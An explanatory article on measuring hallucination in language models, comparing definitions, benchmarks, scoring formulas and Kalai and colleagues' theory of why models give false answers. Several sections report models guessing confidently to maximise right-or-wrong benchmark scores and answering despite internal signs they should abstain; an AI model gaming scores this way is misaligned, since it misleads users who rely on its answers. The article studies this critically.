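# How hallucination rates in language models depend on task, language and method of evaluation

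## What counts as a hallucination and what a rate is

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others, and uses this to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of their statements are false, or have no support in the document a user gave them, yet read just like the rest. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. To measure how often models hallucinate, researchers build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure, and publish the results as percentages.

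Hallucination rates for much the same model can differ widely. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate as low as about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics, and reports 71.8% for GPT-5 on its own benchmark, both without web search. The two figures may come from slightly different configurations, but turning on GPT-5's reasoning mode only lowered the second to 64.8%, so configuration can't explain most of the gap. Nearly everything else about the tests differed. HalluHard's questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each conversation runs to three turns, and the instructions require citations, which the scoring software then looks up.

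Hallucination rates still vary widely among recent models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI systems, reported rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The lowest rate on a revised version of the same test is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This measure leaves correct answers out of the count, so the 92% does not mean that nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were false.

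### Errors, abstentions and judges

The word hallucination covers two kinds of error. A factuality error contradicts facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A faithfulness error contradicts a text in the model's prompt or adds something the text doesn't support. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that tracks these errors in models' summaries of documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the document they are given.

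A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. An ordinary accuracy score treats an abstention and a false answer alike, since neither is correct. The two are very different for a user, and Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that a test of hallucination has to record refusals separately. One part of their benchmark consists of unsatisfiable requests, which name something nonexistent or ask for something impossible. A typical prompt asks for more information about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. No such animal exists, so any confident description of it is a hallucination.

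The judge decides whether an answer contains a hallucination. It may be a person, a formula that compares the answer with a stored one, or another language model. For long answers, the judge usually evaluates atomic claims, which are single checkable statements extracted from the text, because one paragraph can contain nine true claims and one false one. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of questions, answers, claims or tokens (the word fragments that models process), or by the number in some subset of these.

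### Conflicting definitions

In research on generated text, "hallucination" first meant a machine translation that had nothing to do with the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the word spread. Researchers on summarisation applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. As models became able to answer questions from memory, many authors came to use it for fluent text that is wrong about the world.

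Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and apply the term widely, including to miscounted letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues call the miscount an "intrinsic" hallucination because the word in the prompt contradicts it.

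Fan and colleagues define hallucination purely by groundedness, so an output counts as a hallucination if neither the knowledge stored in the model nor the documents in the prompt support it. They exclude faulty reasoning, giving 1+1=3 as an example. They also exclude retrieval errors, in which search software fetches irrelevant documents, and errors that come from stale or skewed training data. They argue that these failures reflect different abilities and need separate tests. That seems reasonable, though the line is hard to draw in practice. A wrong figure in a long answer may come from bad arithmetic or have no basis at all, and readers often can't tell which from the text.

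Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the input, so an answer that faithfully repeats a falsehood from the training data is wrong but not hallucinated. They therefore classify TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, as mainly a test of factuality. One advantage of their definition is that it doesn't require an outside authority on what is true, which can be controversial and changes over time. However, outsiders seldom get to see the training data, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

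Fan and colleagues use much the same definition but object to using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, because a model that contradicts a Wikipedia article may be following some other text it was trained on. They instead ask models for citations and check that the source exists and supports the claim. This method has a drawback too, since it counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination.

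Real training text contains errors and half-truths, as Kalai and colleagues note, and a model that repeats one has hallucinated if the standard is falsehood but not if the standard is groundedness. Their theoretical results cover both standards because they assume training text without errors, and a false statement cannot be grounded in text that is entirely true. Even with such text, a lucky guess could be true but ungrounded.

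Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025) use the term most broadly in *BHRAM-IL*, a benchmark in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. They instruct each model to reply in the language of the question and record a reply in any other language as a "language hallucination". A correct English answer to a Hindi question therefore counts as a hallucination, although most people would call it a failure to follow instructions. Their other category, "factual hallucination", covers any answer in the right language that departs from the reference answer. The benchmark includes mathematics and reasoning questions, so this category includes the kind of slip that Fan and colleagues set aside.

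The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination also vary. A 2023 survey by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, which made the pair standard, defined both terms relative to a source document. Later authors kept the terms but defined them differently.

| Usage | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' survey | Contradicts the source | Cannot be verified from the source, though it may be true |
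| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data; the input neither supports nor refutes it |
| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or external reality |

If a model summarises a document and adds a detail that isn't in it, Ji and colleagues classify the addition as extrinsic, while Bang and colleagues classify it as intrinsic. "Factuality error" and "faithfulness error" are safer terms because each names what the statement conflicts with.

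### A reference world

Liu and colleagues argue that each of these usages compares the output with some reference, which authors often leave unstated. They don't favor any one usage, but argue that anyone who reports hallucinations should specify three things.

The reference world, W, is whatever determines what is true for the task, which may be a document, a database, the current state of a web page, or authoritative records of real events. Formally, W consists of sets of possible states and possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and rules for which combinations are allowed. The view, V, is the part of W the model can observe. When a model answers from memory who won a Nobel Prize, V is empty, but W still exists, so the answer can be false. The conflict policy, P, determines which source takes precedence when two disagree.

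Together these give a truth function, T(x, c), which labels each claim c made in response to an input x as true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of atomic claims in an output y, then y contains a hallucination exactly when T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

Suppose a news article reports that a company called TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and that its shares then fell 8%, when they actually fell 6%. A model's summary of the article gives the revenue as $2.1 billion and the fall in shares as 6%. This example is adapted from one by Liu and colleagues.

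Someone who evaluates summaries takes the article as the reference world. The model is given the whole article, and the policy is that no outside knowledge overrides it. The claim about revenue is then true and the claim about the shares is false, so the summary contains a hallucination. This is a faithfulness error, even though everything in the summary is factual. Suppose the reference world is instead the stock exchange's records, and the policy is that they override the article. The model is still given only the article, but both claims are now true and the same summary contains no hallucination. A summary that copied the 8% from the article would meet the first standard and fail the second. A lawyer who wants a digest of a witness statement needs the first standard, and an investor needs the second.

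The value "unknown" causes more trouble. Suppose the summary also correctly gives the year TechCorp was founded, which the article doesn't mention. In the older summarisation usage this is a hallucination, because the source doesn't support it. Liu and colleagues' formula counts only false claims, and with the article as reference this one seems to be unknown. They could presumably still count it as a hallucination if the rules of the reference world treated the article as complete, so that anything absent from it was false. Their own summarisation example does stipulate a complete and authoritative article. So whether unsupported additions raise the rate can depend on a rule that evaluators may never have written down.

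Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for an inaccurate picture of the world, and to exclude cases in which training or prompting has pushed a model to answer confidently despite its uncertainty. But their formula depends only on the claims in the output, so it also covers a confident guess that turns out to be false. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with guesses of this kind. A judge who sees only the text can't tell a guess from a mistaken belief, so in practice a benchmark will count both.

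Some researchers hold that hallucination is fundamentally a matter of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would make few false statements. Liu and colleagues accept that abstention helps, but they describe a model that operates a web browser and whose internal picture of a page lacks the Submit button. The model can avoid a false statement by reporting that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still doesn't submit the form. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and get little done.

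Nobody can write down a complete reference world for open questions about the world. Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded, dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They concede that the test then measures consistency with the substitute instead of truth, and that conflict policies can be subjective. Artificial settings avoid most of these problems. In chess, the board and the rules determine whether White can take the queen in one move, and a program can check the claim without human annotators. Liu and colleagues' companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), uses grid worlds, chess and tasks in a computer terminal for that reason.

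### The choices behind a rate

Once the definition is fixed, at least five choices still go into the number.

The first is the task, which may be to recall a fact, summarise a document, write code or sustain a conversation, on famous or obscure subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the test behind Artificial Analysis' figures, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It tests recall, while Vectara's leaderboard tests faithfulness to a supplied text.

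The wording of the request also varies. Researchers can invite the model to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues did with the birthday question, or require citations, as Fan and colleagues do. They can also state a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain, or include a false premise and leave it to the model to object.

The instructions, the question and the answer can each be in a different language. Terdalkar and colleagues test their questions with instructions in English and again with instructions in the language of the question. Several studies focus on low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training.

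Readers most easily overlook the choice of denominator. For their short factual questions, Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by all answers that were not refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Fan and colleagues use two denominators in one benchmark. For law, research and medicine, they divide hallucinated claims by all the claims they could extract and verify, taking up to five from each response and excluding claims without a citation. For programming, they divide hallucinated responses by all responses, and they count a response as hallucinated if it contains even one invented function. Their headline figure for each model averages the two kinds of rate.

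Finally, a hallucination rate depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether an output contains a hallucination. Terdalkar and colleagues score most of their short answers by exact match with a stored answer. Vectara's leaderboard uses a purpose-built model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. Other studies use detectors, models trained to mark the hallucinated words or passages in a text. Detectors are rated by their precision, the share of flagged items that are truly hallucinations, and their recall, the share of true hallucinations that they flag. Fan and colleagues use a language model that plans web searches for each claim, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence. The software then opens the sources, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant passages for a verdict. The judge commonly used with LongFact works from search-result snippets alone, so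 it can reject a true claim whose support appears deep inside a paper, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

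## What statistical theory predicts about which questions draw false answers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, and the result is called a base model. Developers then train it further, for example on human ratings of its answers, to make it a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make false statements even if its corpus contains none, and that some kinds of question should lead to many more false statements than others. A separate argument, about how benchmarks award points, is meant to explain why false statements persist after further training.

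### The Is-It-Valid bound

In the proof, Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible string with at least one falsehood in it. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution, p, which gives errors zero probability, and the base model has learned its own distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a generated string is an error.

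Kalai and colleagues then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid strings drawn from p, the other half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this task after a fashion. One labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. The main result links the two rates:

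err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small for a birthday question, which has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all strings it rates above the threshold of 1/|E| and the total probability of those same strings in the training text.

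The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold gets the wrong label, which adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because errors make up half of the test in equal shares. The model generates each of these errors with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so each adds at least twice as much to err. Valid strings below the threshold also get the wrong label, and their contribution to err_iiv is half of the training text's total probability below the threshold. The model's total probability there is within δ of the training text's. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is the probability of generating errors.

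Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, never abstains, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the classifier's test cases, so its error rate, err_iiv, is one half. Here δ is zero and V contains only the right date, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

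Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that rises when the model gives the training text a low probability. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of this penalty as one scales all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, training can still easily reduce the penalty by slightly rescaling those probabilities. The argument doesn't depend on a particular architecture or on predicting one word at a time.

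A base model should generate errors wherever it can't tell valid strings from invalid ones. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they should be more prone to errors about birthdays, which follow no pattern.

### Facts that appear once

For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific floor. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that knowing one person's birthday is no help with another's. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

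err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term allows for luck in which facts the corpus happens to include. It comes to about 12 percentage points for a million examples, but only half a point for a billion. With a large corpus, then, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

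The floor depends on facts the model has seen because it rests on a statistical estimate due to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a corpus indicates how many facts it lacks, and the errors in the theorem come from those missing facts. A model can memorise a fact it has seen once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that does this and guesses only on questions it has never seen answered. Its error rate is close to sr, so the floor can't be much higher in general.

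The 20% example is easy to misread because the theorem divides by the number of training examples, including repeats. Suppose a corpus gives the birthdays of 100 million people, 20 million of them once and 80 million of them ten times each. A fifth of the people appear once, but the singleton rate is 20 million out of 820 million examples, or 2.4%. The theorem's error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the training distribution. A benchmark that gives obscure and famous people equal weight could therefore show a much higher error rate than the theorem's lower bound.

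Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, apply the theorem to several kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem sets no floor. Models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays and death dates of private individuals may appear only in a single obituary. Most references to books and articles should appear repeatedly, because authors publicise their work, yet models are well known for inventing them. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

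Neither version of the paper discusses differences between languages, so extending the rare-fact argument to languages with less text is an inference, though a natural one. Many facts that appear often in English will appear once or never in a low-resource language. If a model learned its facts separately in each language, we would expect more false answers in low-resource languages, with a wide gap for obscure facts and a narrow one for capital cities. The gap should shrink when the prompt includes a document with the answer, and it could reverse for local facts written about mostly in the smaller language.

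Models may well carry facts over from one language to another, in which case what matters is how often a fact appears in all languages combined. Corpus size also doesn't determine the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once), because a small corpus that repeats the same few facts has a low rate. And a model may read and write some languages badly, so a measured gap in hallucination rates between languages would not be enough to confirm that rare facts cause it.

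### The number of possible wrong answers

The general bound is useless for true/false questions. These have one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side can't be above zero. For questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

C is the number of choices per question, or the smallest number if questions differ. G is the set of classifiers one can make from a given family of models by choosing a probability threshold, and opt(G) is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate among them. The table gives the floor for two values of opt(G), treating a birthday as a question with 365 choices.

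| Type of question | Choices | Floor if opt(G) is 10% | Floor if opt(G) is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Four-option multiple choice | 4 | 15% | 75% |
| Birthday, no abstention | 365 | 19.9% | 99.7% |

The last column shows what random guessing would produce. The lower bound on the error rate is nearly twice as high for a question with many possible answers as for a true/false question, if the model is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both formats. In practice that ability will also vary with the format, since a random wrong option is easier to reject than a tempting one. The multiple-choice bound has no δ term, so unlike the others it doesn't require a calibrated model.

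Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same prompt with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it has to give "her" the same probability after both prompts. If it outputs "her" 70% of the time and "his" otherwise, it is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He". Whatever the percentage, the average error rate over the two prompts is one half, and the theorem gives the same figure with C = 2 and opt(G) = 1/2.

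The trigram model fails because of how it represents text, and more data would not help. Kalai and colleagues give a similar explanation for miscounted letters. Models process DEEPSEEK as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out before it answers, reliably counts one D. Models should also make errors on questions that no efficient program can solve, such as decrypting a message without the key, and on questions unlike the training text. For example, some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the riddle rarely appears in that form in the training text.

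### Which models the theory covers

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though many writers have called it inevitable without that qualification. They describe a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. A model that always abstains doesn't hallucinate either. Both are consistent with the general bound because their δ is large.

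Calibration in this sense means that the model's output has roughly the same statistics as the training text, which can conflict with honesty. People who write about a birthday usually know it and state it outright, so a calibrated model will state birthdays just as often, including those it has never seen. A good assistant would say that it doesn't know those, which makes it miscalibrated by this measure. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues accept that aligned models should therefore be poorly calibrated. Their 2025 paper also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

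Most published hallucination rates are for assistants that have been through this further training, so the general bound and the singleton floor don't set a minimum for those rates. They do suggest which questions an assistant is more likely to get wrong, because further training has to correct or suppress whatever errors pretraining left behind, but they don't yield percentages. In a talk on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala calls the work entirely theoretical. In the *Nature* version, they cite one empirical follow-up, by Miao and Kearns, as largely corroborating the link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

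### Extensions and a different impossibility argument

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, under certain assumptions, giving up calibration does not stop a model from hallucinating if it "innovates", meaning that it gives any probability to statements that are not in its training data. They use a simpler framework from Kalai and Vempala (2024), which has no prompts and treats any statement that the source of the corpus could produce as a fact and everything else as a hallucination. They assume that there are at most K facts, that K is tiny compared with the number of unseen statements, |U|, and that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are facts. A model that innovates then hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated.

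A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will put most of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates its probability on a single unseen statement will almost certainly have picked a false one. Nearly every new statement the model generates is therefore a hallucination. If one unseen statement in a million could be a fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the new statements the model generates are false. A larger corpus doesn't help unless it makes the model generate new statements less often.

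This is compatible with the database program, which never outputs anything new. But the assumption about clues is very strong. A model that has learned addition can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together, and the framework does not allow for this, so the result is best read as a claim about arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava also tested simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new text closely tracked the share of hallucinations, whether a person or any of four language models identified them. However, "hallucination" there meant text that couldn't pass for a review, and they say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

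Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first input, the second about the second, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. They add that a model that always answers yes or no when asked whether a computer program eventually stops will be wrong about infinitely many programs. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in general.

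Mohsin and colleagues disagree with Kalai and colleagues mostly about abstention. Kalai and colleagues consider a refusal to answer a valid response, while Mohsin and colleagues consider it another kind of failure. The argument from computation doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong about ordinary questions, or which ones, so it can't explain why rates differ between benchmarks.

Assistants can also answer falsely when they have some internal indication that they shouldn't answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produced its first word, they took its score for the most likely opening of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. When they compared an answerable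 question with an unanswerable one, the result was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another. False answers therefore depend on a model's threshold for answering as well as on gaps in its knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish what determines this threshold.

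### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think models give false answers partly because of how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Let q(r) be the probability the model assigns to response r earning the point. The expected score is then q(r) for giving r and zero for abstaining. Some response must be correct, so the values of q(r) over the finitely many possible answers add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a q(r) above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing useful.

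Guessing can add many false statements while barely improving accuracy. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random will get two or three right on average. Compared with a model that abstains, its accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points higher, but it makes some 997 more false statements.

Real models show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. The researchers also tried a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut errors from about 28% of questions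 to about 9%, but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models tested, so a developer who cares about accuracy scores has a reason not to adopt the method.

To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together they cover science, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer, though this is inferred from the guidelines,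 not measured.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some of them give a model little occasion to abstain. IFEval, for instance, mainly checks whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas. HELM, the source of one of the leaderboards, also includes less prominent tests in which "I don't know" can be the correct answer. Developers still advertise their scores on these benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and training methods with such scores in mind. Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring of the main benchmarks, for instance by stating a confidence target in each question, than add more specialised tests of hallucination.

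The proof shows that guessing maximises the score, but not that the pursuit of scores made assistants guess. In its own summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Testing the causal claim would require training otherwise identical models under different grading schemes and comparing how often they abstain.

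## How the scoring formula changes the rate

The same set of answers can give different hallucination rates, depending on the denominator. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers make up 21% of all questions, 57% of the questions it tried to answer, and 25% of wrong answers and abstentions combined. For o4-mini, which rarely abstained, the same three rates are 77%, 79% and 97%. o4-mini's rate is therefore 1.4 times GPT-5-mini's when only attempted questions are counted, but almost four times as high with either of the other denominators.

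### The three measures in AA-Omniscience

To calculate the hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis divides by the number of responses that weren't correct. Jackson and colleagues launched the company's AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Version 1.1, with a revised set of questions, followed in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, using authoritative sources. Each question was meant to have one short, exact answer that only an expert would know. Models have to answer without documents or search tools. They are told to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

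Another language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, because it is close but not detailed enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grade is "not attempted".

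Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Partial answers neither add to the score nor subtract from it, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by giving vague answers instead of wrong ones.

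Any two of these measures determine the third. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model didn't answer correctly gives its wrong answers as a share of all questions. Subtracting that share from the accuracy gives the net score.

Each measure also favours a different strategy. Guessing every time maximises accuracy, for the reason Kalai and colleagues gave. Abstaining every time reduces the hallucination rate to zero. A correct answer can't lower that rate, because it only shrinks the denominator. Answering adds q − (1 − q) points to the net score on average, where q is the model's probability of being right, so the model should answer when q is above one half. The instructions don't mention this threshold, so a model has to use its own.

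The choice of a one-point penalty is somewhat arbitrary. At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of zero, and answering would raise its expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeded one third.

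### A worked example from early 2026

In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%. These figures come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Judging by the hallucination rates, Gemini's answers seem far less trustworthy.

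However, the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that Gemini didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 0.88 × 46%, or about 40%, of all questions. Claude gave wrong answers to 0.58 × 57%, or about 33%. Leaving partial answers aside, Gemini answered about 94% of the questions and Claude about 76%. Dividing the wrong answers by these totals shows that about 43% of the answers each model gave were wrong.

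The models differed in how often they answered. Gemini abstained or gave a partial answer on about 6% of the questions, and Claude on about 24%. Gemini's extra attempts included more right answers than wrong ones, so its net score was higher, 13 against 10. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* likewise attributes Gemini's score mainly to its accuracy.

The newsletter describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because 54% correct and 88% incorrect would add up to 142%. The mistake is easy to make because most people would expect a "hallucination rate" of 88% to mean that 88% of what the model says is false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* comes closer, explaining another Google model's 91% rate as a tendency to bluff when the model doesn't know the answer.

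Accuracy can also stay almost the same while wrong answers become much rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the next model in the series, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, according to Artificial Analysis. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, compared with about 40% for its predecessor.

The net score can also hide large differences between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores on the original questions of 42 for that model and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, so it was wrong on about 8% of the questions. Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 19%. The net scores are close because the formula gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so Astra's additional right answers almost exactly offset its additional wrong ones.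 That weighting might suit someone preparing for a pub quiz, but probably not a hospital.

### Standings in December 2026

Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It did not answer the other 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%. Both figures are rounded, so the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

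Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model from Liquid AI that can run on a phone, is next at 8%. The table below uses figures for Carbon's high setting, where its hallucination rate is 11%, and Liquid AI's own results for LFM3-1.7B on the 10% of questions that are public. The columns for wrong and other responses, and for errors among answers given, are calculated from the published figures.

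| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% | 46 |
| LFM3-1.7B (public questions) | 7% | 7% | 86% | 7% | 48% | 0.5 |

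The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Both Gemini models answer many questions correctly and abstain on most of the others, so their answers are rarely wrong by any measure. Argon's rate on the original questions was 15%, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

LFM3-1.7B has a low rate for a different reason, which is that it rarely commits to an answer. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), it answers only 7.07% of the public questions correctly and has a non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) of 92.93%. This means it is wrong on about 6.6% of the questions and abstains or gives a partial answer on about 86%. When it commits to an answer, it is wrong nearly half the time. Fable's hallucination rate is about seven times LFM3's, yet only about one in eight of Fable's answers is wrong. The public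 questions are a fair guide to the rest, as Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on public and private questions across 86 models.

LFM3 has a better net score than some more accurate models because it abstains on almost every question. Liquid AI reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a somewhat larger model, has an accuracy of 15.67%, more than twice LFM3's. But Qwen3.5-4B answers nearly every question and gets about 73% of all questions wrong, so its hallucination rate is 86% and its net score is −57. Among small models, abstaining almost every time is still a good way to rank higher by net score, as it was among all models at launch.

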